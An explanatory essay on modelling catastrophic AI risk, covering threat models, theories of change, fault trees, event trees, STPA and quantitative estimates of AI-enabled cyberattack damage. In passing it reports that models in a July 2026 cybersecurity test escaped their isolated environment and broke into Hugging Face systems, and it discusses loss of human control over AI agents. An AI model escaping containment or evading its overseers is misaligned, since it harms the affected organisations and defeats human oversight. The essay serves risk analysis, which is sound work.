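# From AI Capabilities to Catastrophe: Modelling the Path and Choosing Where Safety Work Should Act

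## What are a threat model and a theory of change?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI systems will cause, or help people to cause, harm on a very large scale. The researchers, companies and governments trying to reduce this risk rely on two kinds of causal account. A threat model describes a sequence of events through which AI could lead to a given harm. A theory of change describes how a piece of work, such as a research project or a law, should produce its intended result, and what assumptions that depends on. People often have both in mind without writing them down, which makes it hard to tell how relevant the work is to the harm.

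### AI-written phishing, from capability to harm

Phishing is fraud by message. Someone writes to you posing as your bank or your boss, and hopes that you will click a link and give away a password. Spear phishing is the tailored kind, with details about the recipient worked in. Doing it well used to take time and some skill, and language models can now do it in seconds. That ability is a hazard, a source of possible harm. Nobody has lost anything yet. A harm is damage that has happened in the world, in this case money gone from somebody's account. The sequence of events that leads from the hazard to the harm is a pathway:

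1. A fraudster gets hold of a model that will write the messages.
2. The fraudster sends them, and some get past the spam filters.
3. A recipient clicks.
4. The recipient types in a password or approves a payment.
5. The fraudster moves the money before the bank notices.
6. The victim fails to get it back.

Each event is a step to which we can assign a probability and apply a safeguard (any measure meant to make the step less likely or reduce its consequences). *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on how societies might adjust as AI spreads, uses the same fraud as its example and describes safeguards throughout the sequence: law enforcement to deter people from sending the messages, spam filters and public awareness to prevent password theft, and insurance or compensation for people whose passwords the fraudster has already used.

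The click is the step for which there is good experimental evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested four kinds of email on human subjects. Control emails got 12% of recipients to click, emails by human experts 54%, fully AI-generated emails 54%, and AI emails that a person could edit 56%. The models date from 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but the comparison is still instructive. The fully AI-generated emails got four and a half times as many clicks as the control emails and the same number as the experts' emails, which cost far more to produce for a large audience. Uplift, the increase in an actor's success, speed or reach from using AI, therefore depends on what that actor could have done without it.

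Clicking on a phishing message also doesn't always lead to a loss. Complaints to the FBI about phishing and spoofing fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 193,000 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025, when $215 million was lost, according to Strozniak (2026), in *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*. We would expect complaints to have risen if more persuasive messages led directly to more harm. But the FBI also counted AI-related scams of all kinds for the first time, and KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and $893 million lost. The average loss per complaint was about $40,000 for these scams, compared with about $1,100 for phishing. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and the FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*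 notes.

These figures are enough to show that one can't infer harm directly from capability. They don't establish how much AI-written phishing costs, because complaints cover only what victims report, a fraud that starts with a phishing email may be recorded as an investment scam, and nobody knows what the losses would have been if fraudsters had had no AI.

### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

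Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, drew the same distinction at a time of public argument over nuclear power. In their example, the ocean is a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat but only a small one to someone on the Queen Elizabeth. They wrote this as a symbolic equation, risk = hazard / safeguards, to show that more safeguards can make a risk as small as you like but never zero. Awareness alone counts as a safeguard, because a hole in the road is less dangerous to a driver who knows about it.

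Their formal definition starts from three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

In a footnote, they define a hazard as the same set without the probabilities. A capability score contains even less, because it specifies neither a scenario nor the damage. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that most public attempts to estimate AI risk only measure what models can do, and that such scores are only inputs to a risk estimate. For example, a perfect score for writing phishing emails doesn't show who will send them, to whom, or what might stop them.

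Kaplan and Garrick also objected to the common formula "probability times consequence". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a firm faces a 20% chance of losing $1,000 to fraud, a 5% chance of losing $50,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing $5 million, and that at most one of these will happen. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $7,700. This single figure doesn't show that about two thirds of it comes from an event that will almost certainly not occur. Kaplan and Garrick would instead sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities from the worst one downwards: a 0.1% chance of losing $5 million or more, 5.1% of losing at least $50,000, and 25.1% of losing at least $1,000. Plotting these gives a risk curve, and they define the risk as the whole curve rather than its average. The difference matters most for catastrophes. A one-in-a-hundred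 chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of 100 million deaths have the same expected toll, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem.

An event that has never happened can still have a probability, if probability means a degree of belief given what one knows. Kaplan and Garrick used the word this way and kept "frequency" for the results of repeated trials. Risk, in this sense, depends on what the observer knows. They mention a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. Because he didn't know it was there, he would have said that reaching inside was perfectly safe.

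A risk analysis can list only the scenarios that someone has thought of. A critic of reactor safety studies said he would never trust one, because the list of possible accidents is infinite and any analysis is finite. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a residual category, "other", to which the analyst must also give a probability. They also replied that incompleteness is no argument against reactors in particular, because an analysis of any alternative is just as incomplete. This second reply seems to work only if the unlisted scenarios matter about equally for every option, but a new technology plausibly has more of them than an old one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think this is true of AI: engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor fails, while general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings where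 nobody can draw up such a list.

A threat model is an account of one or more pathways by which AI could cause a given harm. A risk model is a threat model with estimates of how likely each step is and how large the harm would be. Fault trees and similar diagrams can lay out the steps. Touzet and colleagues reserve "threat model" for cases with an adversary who intends the harm, which suits fraud and terrorism. The wider sense used here also covers harm that no one intends. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. An account of how such an event could lead to something worse should include steps and probabilities, just as an account of harm by a criminal gang should.

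### Where theories of change come from

The term "theory of change" comes from American social policy. In the early 1990s, foundations were funding programmes to improve health care, schooling, housing and jobs all at once across whole poor neighbourhoods, and some influential people at the foundations doubted that the usual evaluations suited work this broad. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995), Carol Weiss proposed that evaluators write down every assumption about how and why a programme is supposed to work, then collect evidence on each, so that if the programme fell short they could see where it had gone wrong.

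Weiss's example is a job-training course for disadvantaged young people. She broke the seemingly single step from training to work into fifteen smaller ones. Young people have to hear of the course, sign up and keep coming. The trainers have to turn up and teach something useful. Jobs with adequate pay have to exist, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay. Even if each step succeeded nine times out of ten once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed only about one time in five. Weiss reports that the best such programmes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 percent, and that one in San Diego, which policy circles celebrated for a gain of about 6 percent after two years, had lost part of that gain by the fifth year.

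A theory can also be wrong from the start. If young people are out of work because the local economy has no jobs, even excellent training will help few of them find work. Weiss wrote that "in a sense, all policy is theory." Anyone who adopts a policy is betting that doing A will lead to B.

Planners now usually draw a theory of change as a row of boxes joined by arrows, from inputs (money, staff, expertise) through intermediate outcomes to a final outcome. Each arrow stands for an assumption, often more about the programme's surroundings than about the programme itself. Connell and Kubisch therefore included context, alongside activities and outcomes, in what an evaluator must study (1998 definition, reproduced in the Global Family Research Project's *Facing the Challenge of Evaluating a Complex Multi Site Initiative*).

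### Joining the two

A threat model describes how a hazard could lead to harm. A theory of change explains how someone's work is meant to bring about the outcome they want. If that outcome is a reduction in some harm, the theory has to identify which step between the hazard and the harm the work would affect.

Suppose a university group studies how to recognise AI-written phishing. Its inputs are salaries and sample messages, and the intermediate outcomes are a detector that works and mail providers that install it. The theory of change connects to the threat model's pathway to harm at the spam filter. The rest of the argument depends on the threat model, in which fewer messages arrive, so fewer people click and fewer lose money. Any of these steps can fail. For example, providers may decline the detector because it also blocks legitimate newsletters that companies wrote with the same models,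 or fraudsters may send ten times as many messages.

A group can measure an intermediate outcome and stop there if the later links in the chain are well established. Weiss gives the example of stop-smoking courses, whose evaluators only count how many participants quit, because researchers showed long ago that quitting prevents illness and death. Few links in AI safety are that well established. Phishing is one of the best-documented cases, yet an experiment found that AI emails drew many more clicks than the control emails while national complaints were falling. A group that can show only a working detector still needs an argument for every later link.

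An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, used to inform a decision. The claim that better evaluations make AI safer may well be true, but as stated, no observation could count against it. It doesn't specify a harm, a step leading to it, or anyone who would act differently because of the result. A test can change a step only by changing someone's decision.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm. An evaluation should therefore specify the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, and the bottleneck that the model weakens. It should also specify the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, the obstacles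 that remain, and whether defenders gain from the same capability. A theory of change also needs to specify who will decide what once the result is in, which this list omits.

A testable version of the claim might be the following. Before release, testers will check whether people with no experience of fraud can use the model to match an expert's click rate. If they can, the developer's head of deployment will withhold bulk messaging until the company can detect fraud campaigns, and within six months half as many such campaigns will run on its service as on a comparable service without the restriction. This version specifies a step (the fraudster's access to a capable model), a decision-maker and an expected effect. It could prove false in several ways. For example, the company might release the full product despite a positive test. The claim could also be true without victims being any better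 off, if the fraudsters had moved to another service, so the group would have to count total losses as well.

### What counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model (roughly, one trained with a very large amount of computing power) will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition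 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, which amounts to a rough test of uplift.

The number is a choice, and an earlier version of the bill, which California Assembly staff analysed, set it at more than 100 people. The law also leaves the method of assessment largely open, as Jackson and colleagues observe of several such rules. Two companies could therefore apply the same threshold and reach quite different answers.

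Many people who work on AI risk set a far higher bar for catastrophe, namely human extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can never again correct or stop the AI systems that act against their interests. This means reading the probability much further to the right on Kaplan and Garrick's curve, where different pathways matter. For example, a chemical attack that kills 200 people in one city is a catastrophe under SB 53 but does not come near extinction. The value of safeguards also changes, because compensation and rebuilding help a great deal after a billion-dollar cyberattack but are useless after extinction.

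An outcome could also meet the higher threshold without meeting the lower one. If people lost control over decades, through thousands of small delegations to AI systems, there might be no single incident that counts under SB 53, even though the outcome would be close to the worst possible.

AI-written phishing meets neither standard. All the AI-related fraud reported to the FBI for 2025 adds up to less than $1 billion in losses, spread over more than 22,000 complaints, and when a human fraudster directs the work, the condition about oversight isn't met either. But phishing can also get an intruder a password to a hospital or a power company. It is then one step in a longer pathway, and how much a better spam filter reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how easily the intruder could get in another way.

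## How is the path from an AI capability to a harm drawn?

Suppose criminals use an AI system to break into a hospital's network and disable its computers, hoping for a ransom, and patients die as a result. A diagram makes it easier to see all the ways the criminals could get in, and what else has to go wrong before anyone dies. Engineers have drawn such diagrams for nuclear reactors and spacecraft for decades.

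### Working backward: fault trees

A fault tree starts from the event the analyst wants to prevent, called the top event, and works back to its causes. Here the top event is patients dying because the hospital's computers are down. Causes that must all occur to produce the event go under an AND gate, and causes that are each enough on their own go under an OR gate. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at events simple enough to study directly.

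For patients to die, the intruders have to get in, nobody notices them in time (N), the hospital fails to restore its computers from backups within a day (B), and staff can't cope by treating urgent cases on paper or sending them elsewhere (C). These four go under an AND gate. Getting in has an OR gate beneath it. An employee gives away a password in reply to an AI-written message (M), or the criminals exploit a flaw in the hospital's software that the AI system found for them (F), or they buy a password that somebody else stole earlier (P). With "+" for OR and "·" for AND, the tree becomes:

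Deaths = (M + F + P) · N · B · C = M·N·B·C + F·N·B·C + P·N·B·C

Each of the three terms on the right is a minimal cut set, a combination of events that is enough to cause the top event but stops being enough if you remove any one event. All six events together would also cause the deaths, but that combination isn't minimal because the criminals need only one way in.

We can tell without any numbers that even a perfect spam filter would remove only one of the three cut sets. An AI developer that stopped all criminal use of its system would remove two, but criminals could still buy a password. Backups that always worked would remove all three. Backups still may not be the best thing to fund first, because a safeguard at the AI developer could protect thousands of hospitals, while each hospital has to maintain its own backups.

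The tree also makes monitoring and backups look like two separate defences. If the same overstretched IT department neglects both, N and B will tend to happen together, and the hospital is in more danger than the diagram shows. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was a pioneering attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents with fault trees and event trees. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found its treatment of common causes inadequate.

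### Working forward: event trees

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst picks a first event and asks of each safeguard in turn whether it holds. If the first event is that intruders enter the hospital's network, the tree has four branches:

| Does the hospital notice in time? | Do backups restore the computers within a day? | Can staff treat or transfer urgent patients? | Outcome |
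|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | IT staff remove the intruders |
| No | Yes | – | A day of cancelled appointments |
| No | No | Yes | Long delays and heavy costs, but no deaths |
| No | No | No | Patients die |

An event tree includes the milder outcomes, which are missing from a fault tree built around deaths, but it doesn't explain why a safeguard fails. Analysts therefore often use the two together, as Touzet and colleagues note, with a fault tree for each safeguard in the event tree. The backups might fail, for example, because the copies are out of date or nobody has practised restoring them.

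A branch can also hide many steps. An example by Touzet and colleagues begins with the public release of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes and lacks sufficient safeguards. Three yes-or-no questions follow: whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the attacks, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The worst branch ends in widespread failure of the power grid. Getting from a phishing message to a power cut surely takes more than three steps, just as Weiss's single step from job training to a job turned out to be fifteen.

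The yes-or-no branches of an event tree suit a valve better than a criminal, who can fail, learn from the attempt and try something else. An ordinary event tree has no branch that leads back to the beginning. Touzet and colleagues point out that a model which treats each attempt as independent of the last will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

### Joining the two in a bow-tie

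In a bow-tie diagram, the analyst puts an event from the middle of the pathway at the centre, in this case the computers going down. A fault tree on the left shows what can lead to this event, and an event tree on the right shows what can follow. The analyst marks the safeguards along the lines. The AI developer's restrictions, the spam filter and the monitoring are on the left, where they prevent the central event. The backups, the paper records and the neighbouring hospitals are on the right, where they limit the damage. Even a reader who doesn't know what an OR gate is can quickly see that the AI developer has no safeguard on the line that starts with a bought password.

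A safeguard belongs on the right side of a bow-tie only if it would still work after the central event. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie whose central event is people losing effective control over a powerful AI agent, and they include human oversight among the barriers on the right. But if people have lost effective control, their oversight has presumably failed already. A hospital makes the same mistake if it stores its instructions for a computer outage on those same computers.

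### When every part works: System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The diagrams so far show harm resulting from failures, such as somebody falling for a message or a backup failing to restore. Patients can also be harmed when every person and machine does what it is supposed to do. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work, treats safety as a matter of control. The analyst looks for places where the people or machines in charge of a process could fail to keep it within safe limits.

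STPA has four steps. First, the analyst lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them (STPA uses "hazard" to mean such a state, not a source of harm). Second, the analyst maps who controls what, including the instructions that go down and the feedback that comes back. Third, the analyst works out how each instruction could be unsafe. Fourth, the analyst looks for reasons someone might give an unsafe instruction or fail to give a necessary one.

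One instruction in the hospital is the IT manager's order to cut the network off from the outside world. It could be unsafe in four ways:

- Nobody gives the order, because no one on the night shift has the authority.
- The manager gives it after a false alarm, and doctors lose access to records held elsewhere.
- The manager gives it too late, when the computers are already down.
- The manager lifts it too early, with the intruders still inside.

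An analyst working backward from a criminal attack would be unlikely to list the false alarm, since it involves no criminals. The alarm is sensitive, so it sometimes goes off for nothing, and patients are then in danger even though the manager has followed the rules. Such danger often results from mistaken beliefs. For example, the manager may think the backups are sound because the software reports every night that it has copied the files, although nobody has ever tried to restore them.

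In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied this way of thinking to loss of control over AI. They examined each part of a simple arrangement in which people supervise a system that contains an AI: how the supervisors decide, what they believe about the system, the system itself, and the channels that carry instructions and feedback. For each part, they asked how the characteristics of advanced AI could cause control to fail. This gave them a table of prompts for safety staff.

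Much of the table concerns the people who supervise the AI. They may leave a system running even though they see that they should switch it off, because their organisation has come to depend on it. They may drop a precaution after a period without accidents that was only luck. They may overestimate a weak system and give it work that it can't do. Someone who asked only how the AI might malfunction or turn against its users would probably miss most of these failures, and identifying them seems to be the main thing the study gained from STPA.

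Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags bomb plots. One possible cause of failure they identified was a supervisor adding a keyword to the agent's instructions, which makes it worse at detecting threats overall. They found the table straightforward to use, but they had written it themselves and didn't compare it with other methods. We therefore know that it can produce plausible causes, but not whether it produces more of the important ones than other methods do. It also leaves out groups of interacting AI agents and people trying to subvert control, such as the criminals in the hospital example. An STPA produces a long list of things that could go wrong, with no indication of which are likely.

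### Failures that nobody has listed

The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the US nuclear regulator's textbook, defines a system as "a deterministic entity comprising an interacting collection of discrete elements." The analyst has to decide where the system ends and how finely to divide it, and the analysis leaves out everything outside those limits. This is workable for a power station, with its pumps, valves and cables.

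A general-purpose AI system fits this definition poorly. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give two reasons. Nobody can break a modern neural network down into components with known failure rates, and an AI system can discover ways of failing that its designers never thought of. They compare assessing such a system's risks to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

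Fault trees for reactors are incomplete too. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no tree can be complete in the mathematical sense, and asked only that analysts show with reasonable assurance that they have left out nothing large. This seems the right standard, but analysts of general-purpose AI can't yet meet it. Before July 2026, few people listing the ways criminals or AI systems might break into a company would have included another company's security test, but the intrusion at Hugging Face came from such a test.

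Wisakanto and colleagues respond by changing what the analyst lists. Their starting point is probabilistic risk assessment, the practice in the nuclear and space industries of tracing accident sequences and estimating how likely and how severe they are. In place of components, they search through four kinds of aspect:

- Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning a long task.
- Domain knowledge is what it knows, such as how computer security works.
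- Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using the internet.
- Impact domains are where harm could land, such as people's bodies or a society's infrastructure.

The assessor takes one aspect at a time, holds the others fixed, and imagines that aspect at the highest level plausible for the system. If the criminals' AI system has more knowledge of computer security but no means of acting, it becomes a better adviser. If it also has internet access, it might carry out part of the attack itself. The assessor considers harms from incompetence as well as competence. This adds a route to the hospital scenario that involves no criminals, in which the hospital's own AI assistant deletes the patient records by mistake.

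The assessor then traces pathways in both directions. Working forward, perhaps with an event tree, the assessor follows a capability through the break-in and the outage to the patients. Working backward, perhaps with a fault tree, the assessor starts with patients dying for lack of records and looks for whatever could have caused their deaths, including the mistaken deletion. This method still uses the old diagrams but adds a new search for things to put in them.

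That search can miss dangerous combinations of more than two aspects. The assessor checks pairs, but there are too many larger combinations to go through. With 50 aspects (an invented number), there would be 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. For triples, Wisakanto and colleagues advise relying mainly on catalogues of threats that people already know or have thought up. Their example of a dangerous triple is strong reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a system, which together allow an AI system to plan sophisticated attacks. This triple is close to the hospital scenario, and an assessor would find it only because somebody had already thought of it.

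They don't claim to have solved the problem. They chose breadth over depth, reasoning that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. For risks nobody has imagined, they recommend repeating the assessment and leaving a margin of safety.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws much simpler pathways. Each consists of a hazard, an event and a consequence, with a flowchart that fills these in for one example scenario. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with offensive capabilities, the event is an attack, and the consequences include damage to critical infrastructure. A developer can intervene upstream by reducing the model's capabilities, and others can intervene downstream by strengthening defences or limiting the damage from a successful attack. A reader can understand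 this pathway within a minute and compare it with five other risks in the same format.

The comparison also shows that the format doesn't work for every risk. Chin writes that any event could trigger conflict between states racing to develop AI, and environmental damage from data centres doesn't come from a single event. As Chin acknowledges, the diagrams cover only one scenario for each risk and give no probabilities, so they are a starting point and can't replace a fuller search.

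Chin also recommends traditional methods for risks that follow a linear path and STPA for those that don't, such as harms from feedback between institutions. He includes cyberattacks among the linear risks. The hospital's false alarm suggests that this division is too simple. A criminal attack may follow a fairly linear path, but the hospital's response involves people giving orders based on poor information, which STPA is good at examining.

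### Why draw the path before estimating anything?

The diagram may be worth drawing even if its list of failures is bound to be incomplete and its probabilities are mostly guesses. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's probabilities were too high or too low, and were certain that its margins of error were too narrow. They still recommended using fault trees and event trees to uncover the "topology" of accidents when data are poor, provided that analysts stated the limits of their knowledge and felt no pressure to put numbers on what they couldn't quantify.

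Lewis and colleagues had evidence that drawing the paths works even when the numbers are unreliable. The study had concluded that small coolant leaks, human errors and disturbances in normal operation contributed a good deal to the overall risk, and they complained that the regulator's priorities didn't yet reflect this. Six months later, part of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted after a disturbance in normal operation, a small leak through a stuck valve, and operators misreading what was happening. The study had identified the right kinds of failure, but its conclusion rested partly on rough probabilities, so this isn't a pure case of drawing paths without numbers.

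In the hospital's case, the diagram shows that criminals could still get in without AI by buying a password, so it is a mistake to assume that stopping them from using AI would keep them out. It also reveals a bottleneck, since every route in the tree passes through the failure of the backups. Someone can test the backups this week by trying to restore a few files, which is worth doing even without knowing the probability of an attack.

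An incomplete list of routes can still show that a proposed safeguard leaves the hospital exposed, because one open route is enough. But no list of blocked routes can establish that the hospital is safe, because the criminals may use one that isn't on it. Backups can help whichever route the criminals take, including one that nobody has drawn.

A diagram without probabilities doesn't show which path to harm is more likely. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that it discouraged the agency from using quantitative risk analysis. NASA relied instead on qualitative methods, such as listing the ways each part could fail and what would follow, and recognized the importance of probabilistic methods only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A hospital that can afford either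 a better spam filter or a check for stolen passwords also needs probabilities. The two ways in look equally important in the fault tree, so the hospital has to know how often criminals use each to choose between them. Where records are lacking, analysts use expert estimates and Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one step depends on the others.

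## How are numbers put on the steps of a path?

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a gang tries all three routes in the hospital's fault tree. An employee gives away a password in reply to an AI-written message with probability 0.2, the gang finds a usable software flaw with probability 0.1, and a bought password works with probability 0.3. Adding these gives 0.6, which is too high because it counts some attempts twice, namely those in which two routes work. The correct method is to find the chance that every route fails and subtract it from 1:

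P(gang gets in) = 1 − (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.3) = 0.496

For steps that must all happen, the probabilities multiply. If a gang gets in on 49.6% of attempts, goes unnoticed in half of those, and the backups then fail 40% of the time, the computers go down in about 10% of attempts (0.496 × 0.5 × 0.4).

A perfect spam filter would cut the chance of entry by a quarter, from 0.496 to 0.37. A check that stopped every bought password would cut it by 44%, to 0.28. If the two cost about the same, the hospital should choose the password check, whatever the chances that the entry goes unnoticed or the backups fail.

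### From one attempt to a year's damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extend this arithmetic from a single attempt to a whole type of attack. They work mostly at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk, and their basic quantity is a product of four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

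Suppose (with invented numbers again) that 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI then raises the number of gangs by 20%, attempts per gang by 50%, the chance of success from 5% to 8%, and the damage per success by 25%, the expected damage rises to $72 million a year. That is 3.6 times as much, although none of the factors has doubled.

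The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks this gave 560 combinations, most of which the team dropped as implausible, rare or repetitive.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and break the probability of success into the steps of the attack.
3. Estimate every factor for a baseline world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using crime statistics, past cases and expert review.
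4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. So far these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could do tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total damage, with a range.

The second step involves a trade-off between narrow and broad questions. Narrow questions are easier for an expert to answer, and narrow steps reveal bottlenecks. But if you ask only about particular ways of getting in, you leave out the ways nobody listed. An expert asked simply "will they get in?" might have allowed for those. The experts may also picture different attacks when they answer the narrow questions, in which case their combined answers don't describe any attack that could really happen.

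To check the third step of their procedure, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and sent all twelve to a reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three false probabilities. This is reassuring about the reviewer, but the check covered only one person and one scenario.

### Asking experts and combining their answers

No data connect a benchmark score to the number of successful crimes, so the fifth step depends on judgement. The team used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their answers, and then revise them. A typical question is how likely a gang would be to complete a step if a certain task were the hardest its AI system could reliably do. For each question, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies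 in that range. Asking for the extremes as well as a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

These answers can't be combined by multiplying the best guesses, because many of the ranges are lopsided. Suppose an expert's best guess is 100 gangs, but there could be as few as 50 or as many as 900. For quantities like this, the team uses a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

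which gives 225 gangs, more than twice the best guess.

The team then combines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. The computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, records the result, and starts again. All the values in a draw come from the same expert because someone who thinks AI helps attackers a great deal probably thinks so at every step. Mixing experts' answers within a draw would average out these differences and make the final range too narrow.

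That range shows how unsure the experts are about *average* annual damage, so a 90% chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion isn't a 90% chance of losing $1 billion next year. The range also doesn't give the chance of a single billion-dollar attack, which matters most to someone worried about catastrophe and which Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve would show. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risk where rare, enormous losses make up much of the total, and they recommend modelling such losses separately.

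### Nine cyberattack scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. The attackers range from an amateur, who uses phishing to redirect a company's invoice payments, to a leading state's espionage unit, which steals weapons designs. The scenarios in between are data theft, the sale of access to other criminals, attacks that knock a service offline, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large power companies.

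Their indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of tasks built from real software flaws that researchers reported for a reward. The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first was the best available in October 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and the best recorded score on BountyBench was 12.5%. The second was a hypothetical system that could complete every task in both sets.

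The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give about 50 sets of estimates for just one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts, prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. A human expert then checked these estimates for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with October 2025 AI than in the baseline, and significantly higher still with AI that could do every task. The amateur phishing scenario had the largest rise at the October 2025 level. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's skill at gathering information about people and writing personal messages, which agrees with the experiment in which AI-written emails got as many clicks as those of human experts. But neither benchmark tests the ability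 to deceive people, so they are a poor guide to the scenario with the largest rise.

The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the estimated damage fell. One reason was that the simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other seems to be a flaw in the estimates: the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which can lower the average without changing the best guess. For example, if the best guess stays at 100 gangs but the range shrinks from 50–900 to 50–150, the average falls from 225 to 100. The same flaw lowered individual factors in other scenarios, so it may have hidden some uplift there.

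To see what drove the changes, the team gave each factor a share of the total. Because the factors multiply, a factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one. In the invented example, where total damage rose 3.6-fold, the higher chance of success accounts for 37% of the change, the extra attempts per gang for 32%, the greater damage per successful attack for 17% and the additional gangs for 14%. No factor consistently had the largest share across the nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker never did. The simulated experts thought that attackers would risk arrest by trying more often and would lack the infrastructure to do it.

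The team also divided the chance of success among the stages of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers try to achieve. AI made the most difference to getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. Moving between machines and gaining higher permissions were also important in the detailed results. This pattern didn't hold in every scenario, and AI appeared to make getting in harder in some of them. Defenders would therefore be unwise to use these results to decide where to spend money.

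We can compare human and simulated experts only on ransomware against small companies. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when quantities are multiplied, so if three quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times lower. The human experts did estimate a much larger rise in total damage, and the two groups' estimates could differ by more than a factor of ten.

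This doesn't show that the humans were right. One of them apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for attacks with AI that was only a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI. But the simulated experts also made mistakes. They sometimes estimated less uplift from a stronger AI system than from a weaker one, even though the stronger one could do everything the weaker one could. If they are too cautious about quantities in the other eight scenarios as well, the results there are too low, perhaps by a lot.

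Other assumptions push the estimates up. The team assumed that attackers can use all of the AI system's abilities, because none of the developer's safeguards work, and that defenders don't respond. They say the results are illustrative and shouldn't be read as forecasts, and they advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

AI has also changed since October 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The targets included government agencies and technology companies. One campaign can't establish whether AI raises the average damage from espionage, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mostly hinders skilled attackers. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face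 fits none of the nine scenarios, because each begins with a human attacker.

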